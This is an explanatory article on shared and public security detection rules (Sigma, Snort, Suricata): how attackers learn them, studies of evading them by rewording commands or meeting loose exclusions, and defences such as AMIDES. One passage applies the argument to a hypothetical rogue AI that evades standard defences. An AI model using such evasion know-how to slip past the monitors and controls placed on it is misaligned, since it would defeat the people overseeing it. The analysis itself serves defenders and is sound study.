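# What attackers learn from shared defences and public detection rules

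## What are detection rules, and why might sharing them be dangerous?

A detection rule, also called a signature, is a written pattern that security software compares with log records, files or network traffic. The software raises an alert when it finds a match. Organisations write some rules themselves and get others from volunteer communities that publish them free or companies that sell them by subscription. Sharing rules saves a lot of duplicated work, since a hospital and a car maker face many of the same attacks. But attackers can also download the free rules and buy many of the others. An attacker who works out how to evade one widely used rule may then be able to evade it everywhere it is used.

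### Inside a rule

Sigma is an open format for rules that work on logs, the records that computers and online services keep of their activity. SigmaHQ, the project behind the main public repository of Sigma rules, offers more than 3,000 of them for free. The example in Sigma's documentation is a short rule called "AWS Root Credentials". AWS is Amazon's cloud computing service, and each customer account on it has a root user that ordinary permission settings do not limit. *AWS Management Console Root Login*, the vendor Elastic's notes on a similar rule, explains that Amazon tells customers to secure the root credentials and use them only for a few tasks, such as closing the account. Any use of them is therefore worth checking.

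| Part | Text in the rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Log source | product `aws`, service `cloudtrail` | Limits the rule to CloudTrail, the log of activity in an AWS account |
| Selection | `userIdentity.type: Root` | Matches records in which the root user acted |
| Exclusion (named `filter` here) | `eventType: AwsServiceEvent` | Matches events that Amazon's own services generated |
| Condition | `selection and not filter` | Raises an alert if the selection matches and the exclusion does not |

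When an employee signs in as root, CloudTrail writes a record with the user type Root and an event type other than AwsServiceEvent, so the software raises an alert. If one of Amazon's services generates an event under the root identity, both the selection and the exclusion match, and the software raises no alert. The activity of an intruder using an ordinary administrator's stolen password never matches the selection, whatever damage they do. The rest of the file gives human readers a severity level (medium) and a note that some legitimate tasks require the root user.

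Anyone can work this logic out by hand. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, a study of nine years of changes to Sigma's repository, set out the conventions. Where a selection names several fields, all of them must match; where one field carries a list of values, any one value will do. The software evaluates each record by itself, with no memory of earlier ones, so the text of the rule settles whether a given record raises an alert. (Since August 2024 the format has also had correlation rules, which link several records.)

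Exclusions exist because rules produce far more alerts than people can read. Dhananjeyan and U cite measurements from one security operations centre (the team that watches an organisation's alerts), which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Real attacks accounted for 0.01 per cent of them, and 49 per cent were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason. For example, one Sigma rule detects the deletion of important scheduled tasks in Windows, including those of Microsoft's Defender antivirus. Each Defender upgrade removed and re-added its tasks, which set off the rule, so in December 2022 a maintainer excluded machine accounts, which belong to computers rather than people, and wrote the reason in the file.

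The exclusion may be the most interesting line in a rule for an attacker, because it shows when the software will not raise an alert. Its usefulness depends, as Dhananjeyan and U point out, on whether the attacker can meet its conditions. That would be hard with the root rule, because Amazon assigns the event type and the person signed in as root cannot choose it.

### From alert to block

The root rule would normally run in a SIEM, a security information and event management system. A SIEM collects logs from across an organisation, including its servers, sign-in systems and cloud accounts, and checks them against rules. SIEMs use different query languages, so a converter first translates the Sigma rule into the one the organisation's SIEM uses.

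A network intrusion detection system, or NIDS, monitors traffic, usually at a choke point in the network. Its rules describe addresses, ports, protocols and the content of packets. Snort, which Cisco maintains, and Suricata are the most widely used open-source systems that use such rules. Endpoint detection and response software, or EDR, runs on individual computers. It can detect when programs start, files change and users log on, and it can stop a program that it classifies as malicious.

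An alert does not stop an attack by itself. In a SIEM, it usually joins an analyst's queue. As Asad and Gashi (2022) explain in *Dynamical analysis of diversity in rule-based open source network intrusion detection systems*, a NIDS outside the path of the traffic can only report, while one in the path can drop whatever matches a rule, which makes it an intrusion prevention system. What each rule does depends on a setting. For example, in a list of new rules from February 2018, Cisco (2018) marked one rule as off under its "Connectivity" and "Balanced" policies and as "drop" under its "Security" policy.

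Vendors have reason to be cautious about setting rules to block connections. A false alarm wastes an analyst's time, but a false block can cut off a paying customer. A block also gives the attacker a strong hint that a rule matched, because the connection fails immediately, while an alert sent quietly to an analyst gives no hint.

### How rules reach their users

Snort's rules come in three sets, which Snort (2014) described when it reorganised them:

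- The community set consists of users' submissions that Snort's own team has tested and approved. It is free and open source.
- Subscribers pay, at that time $29.99 a year per sensor for personal use and $399.99 for a business, and they receive new rules at the same moment as customers of Cisco's commercial product.
- Registered users pay nothing but must accept a licence, and new rules reach them 30 days late.

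By 2024 Snort had changed its licence so that some subscriber content never reaches registered users, even after the 30-day delay. Because of the delay, an attacker who buys a cheap subscription can read a new rule a month before many of the defenders who will depend on it.

Suricata's rules usually come from Emerging Threats, a division of the security company Proofpoint. Suricata's update tool downloads the free set, ET Open, with a single command. According to Emerging Threats' *Frequently Asked Questions*, ET Open contains rules contributed by the community or based on community research, while rules from Proofpoint's own research go into a paid set, ET Pro. By Proofpoint's own count, ET Pro has over 72,000 rules, with 30 to 50 or more added each day. A researcher can buy a one-year ET Pro licence for a single sensor.

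Sigma rules spread further because no single vendor owns the format. Fortinet's *Public Domain Built-in Rules* lists Sigma rules that the company built into its SIEM, each with a link to the public original. SigmaHQ's list of products that use its rules includes IBM's QRadar SIEM and Aurora, an EDR agent from the German company Nextron.

The root rule has also been copied into a commercial product. Stellar Cyber's *Rules Contributing to Suspicious AWS Root Account Activity Alert* includes it and credits SigmaHQ, but this copy covers only events from Amazon's sign-in service, while the version in Sigma's documentation covers anything the root user does. Two organisations that both believe they run the same public rule may therefore have different gaps in detection.

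Local settings make organisations' copies of the rules differ even more. Suricata's *Quick Start* describes optional files in which users can enable, disable or modify rules, or change them from raising an alert to dropping traffic. Suppliers also ship some rules switched off. Cisco Talos' *Talos Rules 2026-03-26* (2026), a change log from the research group that writes Snort's paid rules, lists ten new rules for Snort 2.9.20, six of them disabled by default. Download counts are therefore a poor guide to how much organisations' working rules overlap.

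### Shared, public and predictable

Discussions of this danger tend to treat three properties as one. A defence is *shared* if many organisations run it. It is *public* if anyone, including attackers, can find out how it works without special access. It is *predictable* if a person who knows how it works can tell in advance whether a given action will trigger it. A popular Sigma rule has all three properties, which is probably why people conflate them, but a defence can easily have some without the others.

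Suppose an engineer at a bank writes a rule that raises an alert whenever anyone opens a certain payroll folder at night. The rule is neither shared nor public, because no other organisation runs it and nobody outside the bank has seen it. But it is still predictable, because the same action at the same hour always gives the same result, and a dishonest employee who learned of the rule could plan around it.

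The Snort subscriber set is shared and predictable but not quite public. Its licence forbids free redistribution, and the change log shows non-subscribers only the rules' titles. They can see that Talos has a new rule for a trojan called EDRKiller, for example, but not the pattern it matches. The barrier is low, though, because anyone who pays can subscribe. By contrast, some ET Open rules are fully public, but sensors on default settings do not run them because Emerging Threats ships them disabled for poor performance or risk of false positives.

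A defence can also be public and unpredictable. A tax office might announce that it audits one return in fifty, picked at random. Every taxpayer then knows the method but not whether their own return will be picked. Sigma-style detection rules have no such randomness. An outsider is uncertain only about how an organisation uses a rule: whether it has switched the rule on, whether it collects the right logs, which exclusions it has added, and whether anybody reads the alert.

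The right remedy depends on whether the problem is that rules are public, shared or predictable. Keeping rules secret makes them less public but no less shared or predictable. An organisation that writes its own variations relies less on shared rules, even if it publishes all its variations.

### The argument in four conditions

An *evasion* is a change to an attack that preserves its effect but stops it from triggering the rule. The argument that shared defences are dangerous depends on four conditions.

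1. The attacker can learn the defence, by reading it, buying it or testing against it.
2. Knowing the defence is enough to evade it.
3. The same evasion works at many organisations.
4. The evasion still works when the attacker comes to use it, because defenders have not yet changed the rule.

The argument needs all four conditions to hold. The root rule meets the first, since its text is in Sigma's documentation, but largely fails the second. An intruder who has root credentials and has read the rule still cannot stop Amazon from recording that the root user acted. They can avoid the alert by not using root, but then they give up the powers that made the credentials worth stealing. Other rules are much easier to evade. Dhananjeyan and U cite an earlier experiment in which Uetz and colleagues evaded nearly half of a set of widely deployed SIEM rules in a live company network.

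Several terms are useful for discussing the third condition. An evasion *transfers* when an attacker found it against one defence and it also works against another. A *defensive monoculture* is a state in which many organisations rely on the same product, rule set or model for their defence. The word comes from farming, where a single blight can destroy a whole field of one crop variety. By analogy, a *variety* here means a group of organisations whose defences are similar enough that one evasion works on all of them. Two customers of one vendor may belong to different varieties because one has rewritten its rules, and customers of rival vendors may belong to the same variety because both vendors converted the same Sigma rule. The second case is an example of *correlated failure*, the tendency of defences to fail on the same attacks because they share a weakness. A company that buys two products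 hoping that one will catch what the other misses gets less protection than it expected if both have the same gap.

The fourth condition is that attackers must use an evasion before defenders update the rule. Snort's team publishes new subscriber rules at least twice a week, and Emerging Threats can give a new rule a review date 30, 60 or 90 days ahead, so an evasion that works today may not work next month. But updates help only the organisations that install them. In October 2026 Snort (2026) announced that Cisco Talos would no longer provide rules for any open-source version of Snort 2, the older generation. An organisation that stays on one of these versions keeps whatever gaps its last rules had, unless its own staff close them.

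The same argument may apply to a *rogue AI*, an AI system that pursues aims its developers and operators did not authorise and resists efforts to stop it. Organisations could come to guard against such systems with a few standard, published defences, much as they now use standard rules against human intruders. If all four conditions held in that case, an AI that found a way past one of those defences could get past it wherever else it was used.

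## How much does reading a rule help an attacker avoid it?

The second of the four conditions is that knowing a defence is enough to evade it. *You Cannot Escape Me* (Uetz, Herzog and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, is the most direct test of this for SIEM rules. The researchers took 292 rules from the public Sigma repository, tried to re-enact the attack behind each one, and looked for a way to do the same thing without triggering the rule. They found one for 129 rules, or 44 per cent. The evasions took place on a test machine, not in a live company network as Dhananjeyan and U report. The company network only supplied harmless records for a later part of the study.

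### Testing 292 rules

When a program starts on a Windows computer, Windows or a monitoring tool called Sysmon can record a process creation event. The record includes the program's location, the program that started it, and the command line, which is the full text of the command with its options. Uetz and colleagues used a copy of Sigma's repository from 4 February 2021. Rules for these events were the largest group in it, with 292 of the 707 rules.

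The researchers tested each rule by hand. They read the rule and any threat reports it cited, ran the malicious command on a Windows 10 machine, and confirmed that the rule matched the resulting record. Then they tried to write a different command that would do exactly the same thing without matching the rule. They also checked that the new command did not trigger any other Sigma rule that the original had not triggered. They assumed that an attacker who can start a program can also choose how to write the command, which is hard to dispute.

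| Result | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully evadable | 110 | 38% |
| Partly evadable | 19 | 7% |
| Possibly evadable, not confirmed | 51 | 17% |
| Broken | 12 | 4% |
| No evasion found | 100 | 34% |

A partly evadable rule contains several alternative patterns, and the researchers could get around at least one of them but not all. For the 51 unconfirmed rules, they either lacked the software involved, which was mostly malware, or judged that a conclusive answer would take too much work. If all 51 were evadable, the total would rise to 62 per cent. The broken rules did not detect what their writers intended, even when no one tried to evade them.

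All the evasions changed the wording of a command and preserved its effect. Uetz and colleagues sort them into five types:

- inserting characters that the computer ignores
- substituting an equivalent character or option
- omitting characters that the command does not need
- reordering the options
- recoding a value, that is, writing it in another notation

These changes work so often because the rules often search the command line, which the attacker writes. In 45 per cent of cases, a search term in these rules applies to the command line. Software usually accepts the same instruction in many forms, and a rule writer would have to anticipate all of them. Uetz and colleagues therefore consider it practically impossible to repair the affected rules to cover every variant.

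The 44 per cent figure applies to one type of rule at one date. The repository now holds more than four times as many rules, and contributors have revised many of the old ones. Uetz and colleagues also found a few evasions for rules that cover web requests, changes to the Windows registry (a database of settings) and scripts, but not enough to estimate what share of those rules an attacker could evade.

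More importantly, they observed no attackers and found no reliable data on how common such evasions are in real intrusions. The experiment also had no comparison group of people who tried to evade the same 292 rules without reading them first. So we know that a skilled reader can often find a way around a rule, but not how much reading the rule helps.

### One attack against many rules

An intrusion has many steps, and one step may match several rules, so a count of evadable rules doesn't tell us how a whole attack would fare. In January 2025 the security blog lolcads published a test of a "golden ticket" attack, in which an intruder steals a secret key from a Windows network and uses it to forge credentials. The bloggers took their tools from a public library for imitating the espionage group APT 29. In its original form, the attack triggered 27 Sigma rules and produced 1,564 alerts.

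The bloggers then disguised the attack by renaming files, replacing parts of commands with equivalents, inserting ignored characters, editing the attack scripts, and rebuilding one of the tools with different internal names. With all five changes in place, five rules still produced ten alerts. The post gives the reduction as 99.99 per cent, but a fall from 1,564 alerts to ten is 99.4 per cent.

Even the corrected percentage overstates how complete the evasion was. Renaming two files removed 1,392 alerts, or 89 per cent of the total, but all of them came from two rules that kept raising the same alerts as the scripts ran. The attacker evaded 22 of the 27 rules. Analysts who read any one of the ten remaining alerts would still have had a chance to catch the intruder, but ten alerts are easy to miss in a security operations centre that receives 24,000 or more a day.

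The test also made things easier for the attacker than a real network would. The bloggers had switched off almost every other security measure to study the rules alone, and they point out that Sigma rules are meant to be one layer among several. The test covered only one attack, which relied heavily on scripts. Changes to the command line removed few alerts here, but they might matter much more in an attack that an intruder types by hand.

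### Deliberate and accidental evasion

Uetz and colleagues distinguish purposeful from incidental evasion. In a purposeful evasion, the attacker expects the rule and works around it. In an incidental one, the attacker happens to use a variant that the rule does not cover, perhaps because they always type the short form of an option. Publishing a rule can help attackers only with purposeful evasion, because an incidental evasion would succeed even if the rule were secret.

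The lolcads post sorts its own techniques in a similar way. An attacker might rename a file or choose an equivalent command out of personal preference, or cut unneeded code from a script without meaning to evade detection. Inserting ignored characters or rebuilding a tool with new names is much more likely to be deliberate. On this view, an attacker who had never seen a Sigma rule might have made the change that removed 89 per cent of the alerts. But that change evaded only two rules. To evade the other 20, the bloggers combined several changes, some of which targeted particular words in the rules. An attacker would be unlikely to find that combination by chance.

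Uetz and colleagues note that an attacker can also test an attack against public rules and modify it until none of them match. Without the rules, the attacker has to try each variant on the target, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders. These tests cover only the rules the attacker has, though, so they can't reveal whether the target has also written its own.

### What an attacker can and cannot change

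How much an attacker gains from reading a rule depends heavily on what the rule matches. Some rules match details that the attacker chose for convenience, such as a file name, while others match something the attack has to do to work. In 2013, the security analyst David Bianco introduced a well-known ranking of such clues called the Pyramid of Pain. According to *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024), its central idea is that the higher up the pyramid a defender can detect an attack, the harder it is for the attacker to evade detection.

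The lowest level of the pyramid is file hashes, which are fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. An attacker can defeat a rule that matches a hash by changing a single byte of the file. The levels above hashes cover IP addresses, domain names, other traces on networks and computers, and the attacker's tools. The top level is tactics, techniques and procedures, or the attacker's ways of working. Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* calls these "sticky and expensive for an adversary to change".

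In 2023 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, part of the American non-profit MITRE, developed Bianco's idea into a method for scoring rules, called Summiting the Pyramid. The method measures *robustness*, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Definitions* page describes as the effort an adversary needs to evade a rule. It has five levels:

1. Values that change easily, such as hashes.
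2. Traces of a tool that the attacker brings along.
3. Traces of a tool that is already on the target's computers, which the attacker may find harder to modify.
4. Behaviour that some ways of carrying out a technique cannot avoid.
5. Behaviour that no way of carrying out the technique can avoid.

The method also scores the source of the data. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Overview*, some sources are harder for an attacker to manipulate than others. An ideal rule would therefore match unavoidable behaviour in records the attacker cannot tamper with.

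An intruder might schedule a program to run every night so that they keep their access after the computer restarts. A defender could write a rule that matches the usual command for scheduling a task. But Feffer (2026) explains in *Beyond the Heatmap* that Windows offers several other ways to schedule one, and an intruder who uses them may never type that command. A rule that matches Windows' own record of a new scheduled task is harder to evade because it does not depend on the command. Feffer proposes counting how many of the known ways to carry out a technique a set of rules can detect. If there are eight and the rules detect two, the organisation has covered only a quarter of them, even if its reports list the technique as covered.

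The two evasion experiments are consistent with this. Most of the evasions that Uetz and colleagues found exploit the wording of a command, which the attacker can change very easily. In the lolcads test, most of the ten remaining alerts came from opening remote sessions on other computers. The attack needed those sessions, so the bloggers could not avoid those alerts, even though they knew exactly which rules were raising them. An attacker who reads a robust rule may therefore learn little more than that this part of the attack is likely to be noticed.

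Defenders can't write all their rules at the fifth level, because legitimate users do many of the same things as attackers. Administrators, for example, schedule tasks every day. As Feffer notes, a signal that is difficult to avoid can also be very common in harmless activity, while a specific clue such as a hash gives few false alarms but is easy to change. A robust rule is therefore likely to need exclusions, and a careless exclusion can make it easy to evade. If the rule excludes any program with a certain file name, an attacker only has to use that name.

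### What exclusions reveal

A published exclusion is more useful to an attacker than a published pattern. To evade a pattern, the attacker has to find another way to do the same thing, and there may not be one. With an exclusion, they can carry out the attack unchanged, provided they can meet the exclusion's conditions.

Exclusions are also much harder to guess. If a rule were secret, an attacker who knew the attack well could often still predict roughly what it matches, because the rule's writer studied the same attack. But they would probably never guess its exclusions, because many depend on what happens to run on other people's networks. One in Dhananjeyan and U's data exists because the updater for Notepad++, a text editor, was causing false alarms, which nobody could work out from the attack.

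Sigma's repository contains many exclusions, and maintainers rarely remove them. Dhananjeyan and U examined 8,234 revisions to the rules' detection logic over nine years. Maintainers narrowed rules by adding exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew exclusions 304 times. (These counts come from an automatic test. When the first author checked additions by hand, 48 of the 58 that could be judged were genuine.) Of the 559 rules whose exclusions had ever changed, 86 per cent ended up narrower than they began.

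Dhananjeyan and U also estimate that 86.7 per cent of exclusions are still in force three years after someone adds them. Exclusions lasted just as long even when the rule was the only one in the repository for a particular attack technique. They suggest, but did not test, that exclusions last because people usually review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion prevents those alerts.

Gaps that last this long help meet the fourth condition, because an attacker who relies on a two-year-old exclusion can reasonably expect it to be there next month. In Dhananjeyan and U's data, most removals happened within the first year, and they almost stopped after about two years.

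Many exclusions identify a program by its file name or location. Dhananjeyan and U classified 5,336 of these values by what an attacker would need to satisfy them. A program without administrator rights could satisfy 64.1 per cent. In most of these cases, the exclusion gives only a file name or the end of a path, and anyone can create a file with a matching name. Another 33.0 per cent name a protected location, where an attacker would need special rights to put a file.

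About 12 per cent of the exclusion values are both easy to satisfy and broad, covering a whole folder or a loose pattern. Dhananjeyan and U recommend that defenders review these first, but an attacker could sort the public rules the same way and start with the same exclusions.

One public rule can detect ransomware preparing to encrypt files, but a maintainer excluded every program in the folders where Windows normally keeps installed software. An attacker would need administrator rights to use this exclusion, but could then avoid the rule by running a program from anywhere in those folders. The maintainer knew the exclusion was too broad and left a comment asking users to replace it with the specific programs they run. Three and a half years later the public rule still had the exclusion, and any organisation that had copied the rule without reading the comment had the same gap.

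The 64.1 per cent is not the share of rules that an attacker can evade. Only about one rule in five has an exclusion. The figure treats each value separately, but some exclusions combine a file name with another condition that the attacker would also have to meet. A second rule may also detect the same activity. Dhananjeyan and U studied only the text of the rules, so they cannot say whether anyone has used one of these exclusions in an attack.

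Many of the gaps would take little work to narrow. In one revision, a maintainer replaced five exclusions that gave only file names, including those of common web browsers, with three that gave full locations. The public repository had made the weak exclusions visible to both attackers and maintainers.

### Detecting near misses

In response to their finding, Uetz and colleagues also built AMIDES (Adaptive Misuse Detection System), free software that runs alongside ordinary rules and raises an alert when a command resembles what a rule describes without matching it. It can do this because an attacker who alters a command to evade a rule usually leaves much of it unchanged. The command must still give the program's name and options in a form the computer can process, so many of the words that help identify it remain.

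AMIDES learns from the organisation's own rules and from several weeks of its network records, which are assumed to be harmless. It extracts the search terms from the rules, leaving out those in exclusions. It strips out characters that attackers often insert, splits each command into words, and gives more weight to rare words. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the rules' terms from the harmless commands. If a new command is similar enough to the rules, AMIDES raises an alert and lists the rules that the attacker was most likely trying to evade, which gives an analyst a place to start.

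Using rules as examples of malicious activity means nobody has to collect a large set of real attacks. Public rules then also help defenders detect attacks that the rules themselves miss. When Uetz and colleagues trained a second classifier on records of actual attacks, it performed almost identically to the one trained on rules.

They tested AMIDES with four weeks of records from a network of more than 50,000 users. Fraunhofer, the research organisation where most of the team worked, says the data came from a German government agency. The researchers used the first two weeks for training and the last two for testing, and added 512 evasions they had written for the evadable Sigma rules. AMIDES caught 358 of the evasions, or 70 per cent, and raised no false alerts on more than 74 million harmless events. For 95 per cent of the evasions it caught, the rule being evaded was among the ten it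 suggested.

At a more sensitive setting, AMIDES could detect 75 per cent of the evasions, but only about one alert in ten would have been genuine. There were roughly 145,000 harmless events for every evasion, so even a tiny error rate would produce more false alerts than real ones.

Most organisations may also get worse results than this. The harmless records came from computers that ran only a remote web browser and a few related applications, such as PDF viewers, and they contained just 266 different program names. Employees' own computers run a much wider range of software, which could make harmless commands harder to tell apart from evasions. The same team wrote both the detector and the evasions, and AMIDES removes characters that many of those evasions relied on. All 512 evasions changed the command line, so the test did not measure how well AMIDES would detect an attacker who used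 an exclusion instead.

An attacker could also try to evade AMIDES itself, for example by adding words that are common in harmless commands. Many of the test evasions already contained such words, which made them look more harmless to the classifier. Uetz and colleagues think evading AMIDES would be difficult in practice, because an attacker gets only one chance to avoid detection, but they left the question for future work. AMIDES would at least be harder to predict than a Sigma rule for someone who has read only the public rules, because whether it raises an alert depends partly on the organisation's own records.

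## Can an attacker learn a defence that is kept secret?

Many commercial vendors keep their detection rules secret, so attackers can't look them up publicly. But an attacker can still test attacks against a secret defence, take apart the product that contains it, or get the details from someone the vendor trusted. Secret defences can therefore still meet the first of the four conditions, that the attacker can learn the defence.

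### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers faced this question long before detection rules existed. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. The best known, Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a separate secret that is nowadays a long random number. Armies lose equipment and clerks take bribes, so the enemy will probably find out how the cipher works eventually. The cipher's users can replace a stolen key quickly but may need years to replace the whole system.

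A Sigma rule has no key. The attacker wants to know the pattern itself, and if it leaks, the defender has to write a different rule, which may be hard if there are few ways to recognise the attack. The closest equivalent to a key is whatever differs between organisations, such as their exclusions or the network records that AMIDES learns from.

Kerckhoffs's principle warns against relying on secrecy, but it doesn't require publishing everything. An army that trusts its cipher may still prefer to keep the manual secret. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2004) was more critical of secrecy in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, writing that it usually contributes "only to a false sense of security". However, he was discussing an American proposal to keep reports of network outages secret, not detection rules.

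### When hiding a defence helps

The law professor Peter Swire, in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, a draft paper from 2001, tried to work out when secrecy helps a defender and when it doesn't. His main example is a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser who doesn't know about the pit may well fall in, but one who gets past it will step around it next time and may tell others where it is. Swire concludes that the value of hiding a defence depends on three things:

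- how often attackers can try
- how much they learn from each attempt
- whether they can pass on what they learn

These factors together determine how closely each attack resembles a first attack. Defenders can also make later attacks more like first ones by changing the defence. For example, if they fill in the old pits and dig new ones in random places every night, knowing where the pits were yesterday doesn't help an attacker.

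| Defence | Attempts | What an attempt teaches | What attackers can tell each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden pit | Few and dangerous | Where the pit is | In the past, often little |
| Firewall sold to many companies | Many and cheap | Whether the traffic got through | Everything, almost at once |
| Hidden camera | Any number | Nothing, unless the defender reveals it | Nothing |

Attacks on computers are usually frequent and take few resources. Swire cites a US military report of more than 10,000 attacks a month on its systems. Packaged software, meaning standard programs sold to many customers, is especially exposed because a hacker can buy several copies, experiment on them at home and post the results online. Swire therefore thinks that firewalls and packaged software must withstand attackers who know how they work. It may be better to disclose how these products work, since outsiders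 can then find flaws and press the makers to fix them.

Swire thinks intrusion detection is different, and compares it to a hidden camera. An attacker can walk past a camera many times without learning that it is there, so even after repeated attacks they may know no more about the defence than they did at the first. He concludes that openness may be right for firewalls and packaged software but not, on security grounds alone, for intrusion detection and other surveillance.

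Swire (2004) developed the argument into a journal article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. When he announced it on a mailing list for security researchers, he contrasted their slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the military slogan that loose lips sink ships. Dave Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, replied on the list that Swire was "simply wrong" to find no necessary difference between computer security and physical security. He argued that people know if someone has stolen their chair but may not know if someone has hacked their computer.

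Aitel's objection matters for how Swire's model treats change over time. Swire expects defenders, like attackers, to learn from attacks, and to repair what failed. But if defenders never notice a successful attack, only the attacker learns from it. When attackers have quietly evaded a secret rule for a year, its owner may think there was nothing for the rule to detect.

### Silent alerts and automatic blocks

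A system that only sends alerts is like the camera, but an automatic block is more like the pit because the attacker notices it at once. This suggests that attackers can learn a secret rule through repeated attempts if the rule triggers a block. That is an inference from Swire's model, and no source cited here has measured it.

Suppose one in five variants of an attack gets past a rule, and the attacker picks variants at random. If the rule blocks the others, the attacker will need five attempts on average and has an 89 per cent chance of finding a working variant within ten. They will also know which variant worked and can reuse it elsewhere.

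If the rule only sends an alert, an attacker who sends ten variants will set off about eight alerts without learning which two went undetected, so they have nothing useful to tell other attackers. Trying again hurts the attacker, because each attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice.

The difference between what blocks and silent alerts reveal to an attacker is smaller in practice. Repeated blocks are easy to notice, so a defender may cut the attacker off before they can make many attempts. Acting on a silent alert can also reveal that it exists. An intruder whose stolen account stops working will guess that something gave them away, though they may not know which of their many actions that day did so.

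Swire describes a wartime version of this problem. When the Allies could read German naval messages, they had to decide whether to reroute convoys that U-boats were about to attack. Rerouting would save lives, but it might also reveal to the Germans that their cipher had failed. A security team faces a milder form of this choice, because waiting hides what it knows but gives the intruder more time to do damage. Ransomware can encrypt a company's files very quickly, so it will usually be better to block it and accept that the attacker learns something.

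Attackers can learn a secret rule more easily when organisations share it. Each organisation chooses whether a rule blocks or only alerts, so the same rule can block attacks at one company and silently raise alerts at another. An attacker who learns the rule from being blocked at the first company can then avoid setting off alerts at the second, even though the second company revealed nothing.

### Testing against a copy

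Most organisations buy their detection software, so an attacker can get a copy too and test against it in private. The attacker reads the alerts in those tests, so even silent ones are visible. This is another limit of the camera comparison, which holds only if attackers meet the defence solely on the defender's property.

Criminals have made a business of testing malware against antivirus products. The website AVCheck let malware writers check whether various products would detect their files, until American, Dutch and Finnish authorities shut it down in May 2025. According to the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline*, AVCheck was one of the largest such services in the world, and these services misuse legal antivirus software.

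The authorities also seized related sites that sold "crypting". *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, defines this as using software to make malware hard for antivirus programs to detect. Without knowing any product's rules, a customer could disguise a file, test it, and disguise it again if any product still recognised it.

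According to court filings described in The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*, criminals used the seized sites for more than a decade. Crypting services generally cost between $15 and $1,000, depending on how many tests a customer wanted. The FBI linked one of the seized sites, Cryptor.biz, to the group behind the Ryuk ransomware, and linked a Ryuk developer to accounts at several testing and crypting services.

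Anyone can have a file checked by many antivirus products on VirusTotal, a legitimate website. But as Heise's *Operation Endgame* explains, VirusTotal keeps every file it receives, so a criminal who tests malware there gives defenders a sample. AVCheck's customers paid to keep their tests secret. In terms of Swire's model, they were buying attempts they could learn from without defenders learning anything.

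A service like this is limited because it gives a verdict on a file, while a target may also watch what programs do after they start. The Dutch and American announcements don't include how often malware tested on AVCheck later escaped detection, so they don't show how much the service helped.

The police also tried to deter AVCheck's users by setting up a fake login page that warned them. In January 2026, Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026) reported the arrest of a 33-year-old Dutch man at Amsterdam's airport on suspicion of running the site. Closing one service probably makes testing less convenient, but attackers can still test against antivirus products as long as the public can buy them. Researchers have even trained AI systems against a copy of a security product.

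### Studying what the vendor ships

Testing shows only whether an attack triggers a defence. An attacker who wants to know why can study the product itself. In *Reverse Engineering of Network Signatures*, Mutz, Kruegel and colleagues (2005) did this because NIDS vendors often claimed that secret rules made their products harder to evade. The researchers chose RealSecure, which specialists then commonly considered the most widely deployed commercial NIDS, and downloaded a trial version from the vendor's website.

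They had hoped to extract most of the rules at once, but couldn't because the vendor had written each rule into the program's code instead of keeping the rules in a file. But by examining the program as it ran, they could work out the checks behind a single alert.

They then took one known attack on Apache, a widely used web server, and tried to evade both Snort and RealSecure. They could read Snort's open rules and adapt the attack to them. The version that got past Snort still triggered all three of RealSecure's alerts. After studying RealSecure's checks, they found a version that triggered none of the alerts. For one of the three, they needed only the short description that the vendor published.

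The failure of the first version against RealSecure is better evidence for the value of a different defence than for the value of a secret one. The evasion didn't transfer because RealSecure checked different things from Snort, and it would have failed in the same way if RealSecure's rules had been public.

Mutz and colleagues write in their abstract that security through obscurity does not work, but in the body of the paper they say that secrecy gives "only limited protection". The weaker claim fits their evidence better. They tested one product, and they were skilled researchers with tools they had built for the purpose. The vendor had also made no obvious attempt to disguise its code, and doing so could have slowed them down considerably.

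Mutz and colleagues also explain that an attacker who can't see the rules is at a disadvantage, because someone who can only change an attack and test it again doesn't know which changes are worth making. In the Apache case, such an attacker could have put a lot of effort into disguising a part of the attack that RealSecure's most important rule never checked. Secrecy would have slowed the attacker here, though the paper gives no estimate in hours.

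Attackers who know a rule can also repeatedly send harmless traffic that matches it until analysts stop paying attention to the alerts. Mutz and colleagues found that one of RealSecure's rules raised an alert for any message above a certain length sent to a particular service, whatever it contained. Secrecy had hidden this weakness from customers too. Still, secret rules weren't worse in general. RealSecure's main rule for the Apache attack checked for the flaw itself, while Snort's two written rules matched fragments of particular attack programs.

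Attackers can study a defence based on machine learning even though it has no written rule to find. CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product, used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless, based on file features it had learned from examples. In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian company Skylight Cyber announced that they had analysed the product and found a way to make it accept known malware. They only had to add content that the network associated with harmless software, not rewrite the malware.

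Reports differ on how well this worked:

| Who reported it | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Skylight's researchers, as TechTarget quoted them | Ten leading malware programs of May 2019 | 100% |
| The same researchers | 384 malicious files | Close to 90% |
| SecurityWeek, on the researchers' claim | 384 malicious files | Over 83% |
| Cylance | Its own internal tests | 50% |

The figures come from TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* and SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, with those for the company's own tests taken from the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, puts the researchers' success rate at about 85 per cent. The large gap between that and Cylance's 50 per cent may not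 matter much to attackers, because anyone with a copy of the product can check each modified file and use only those that pass.

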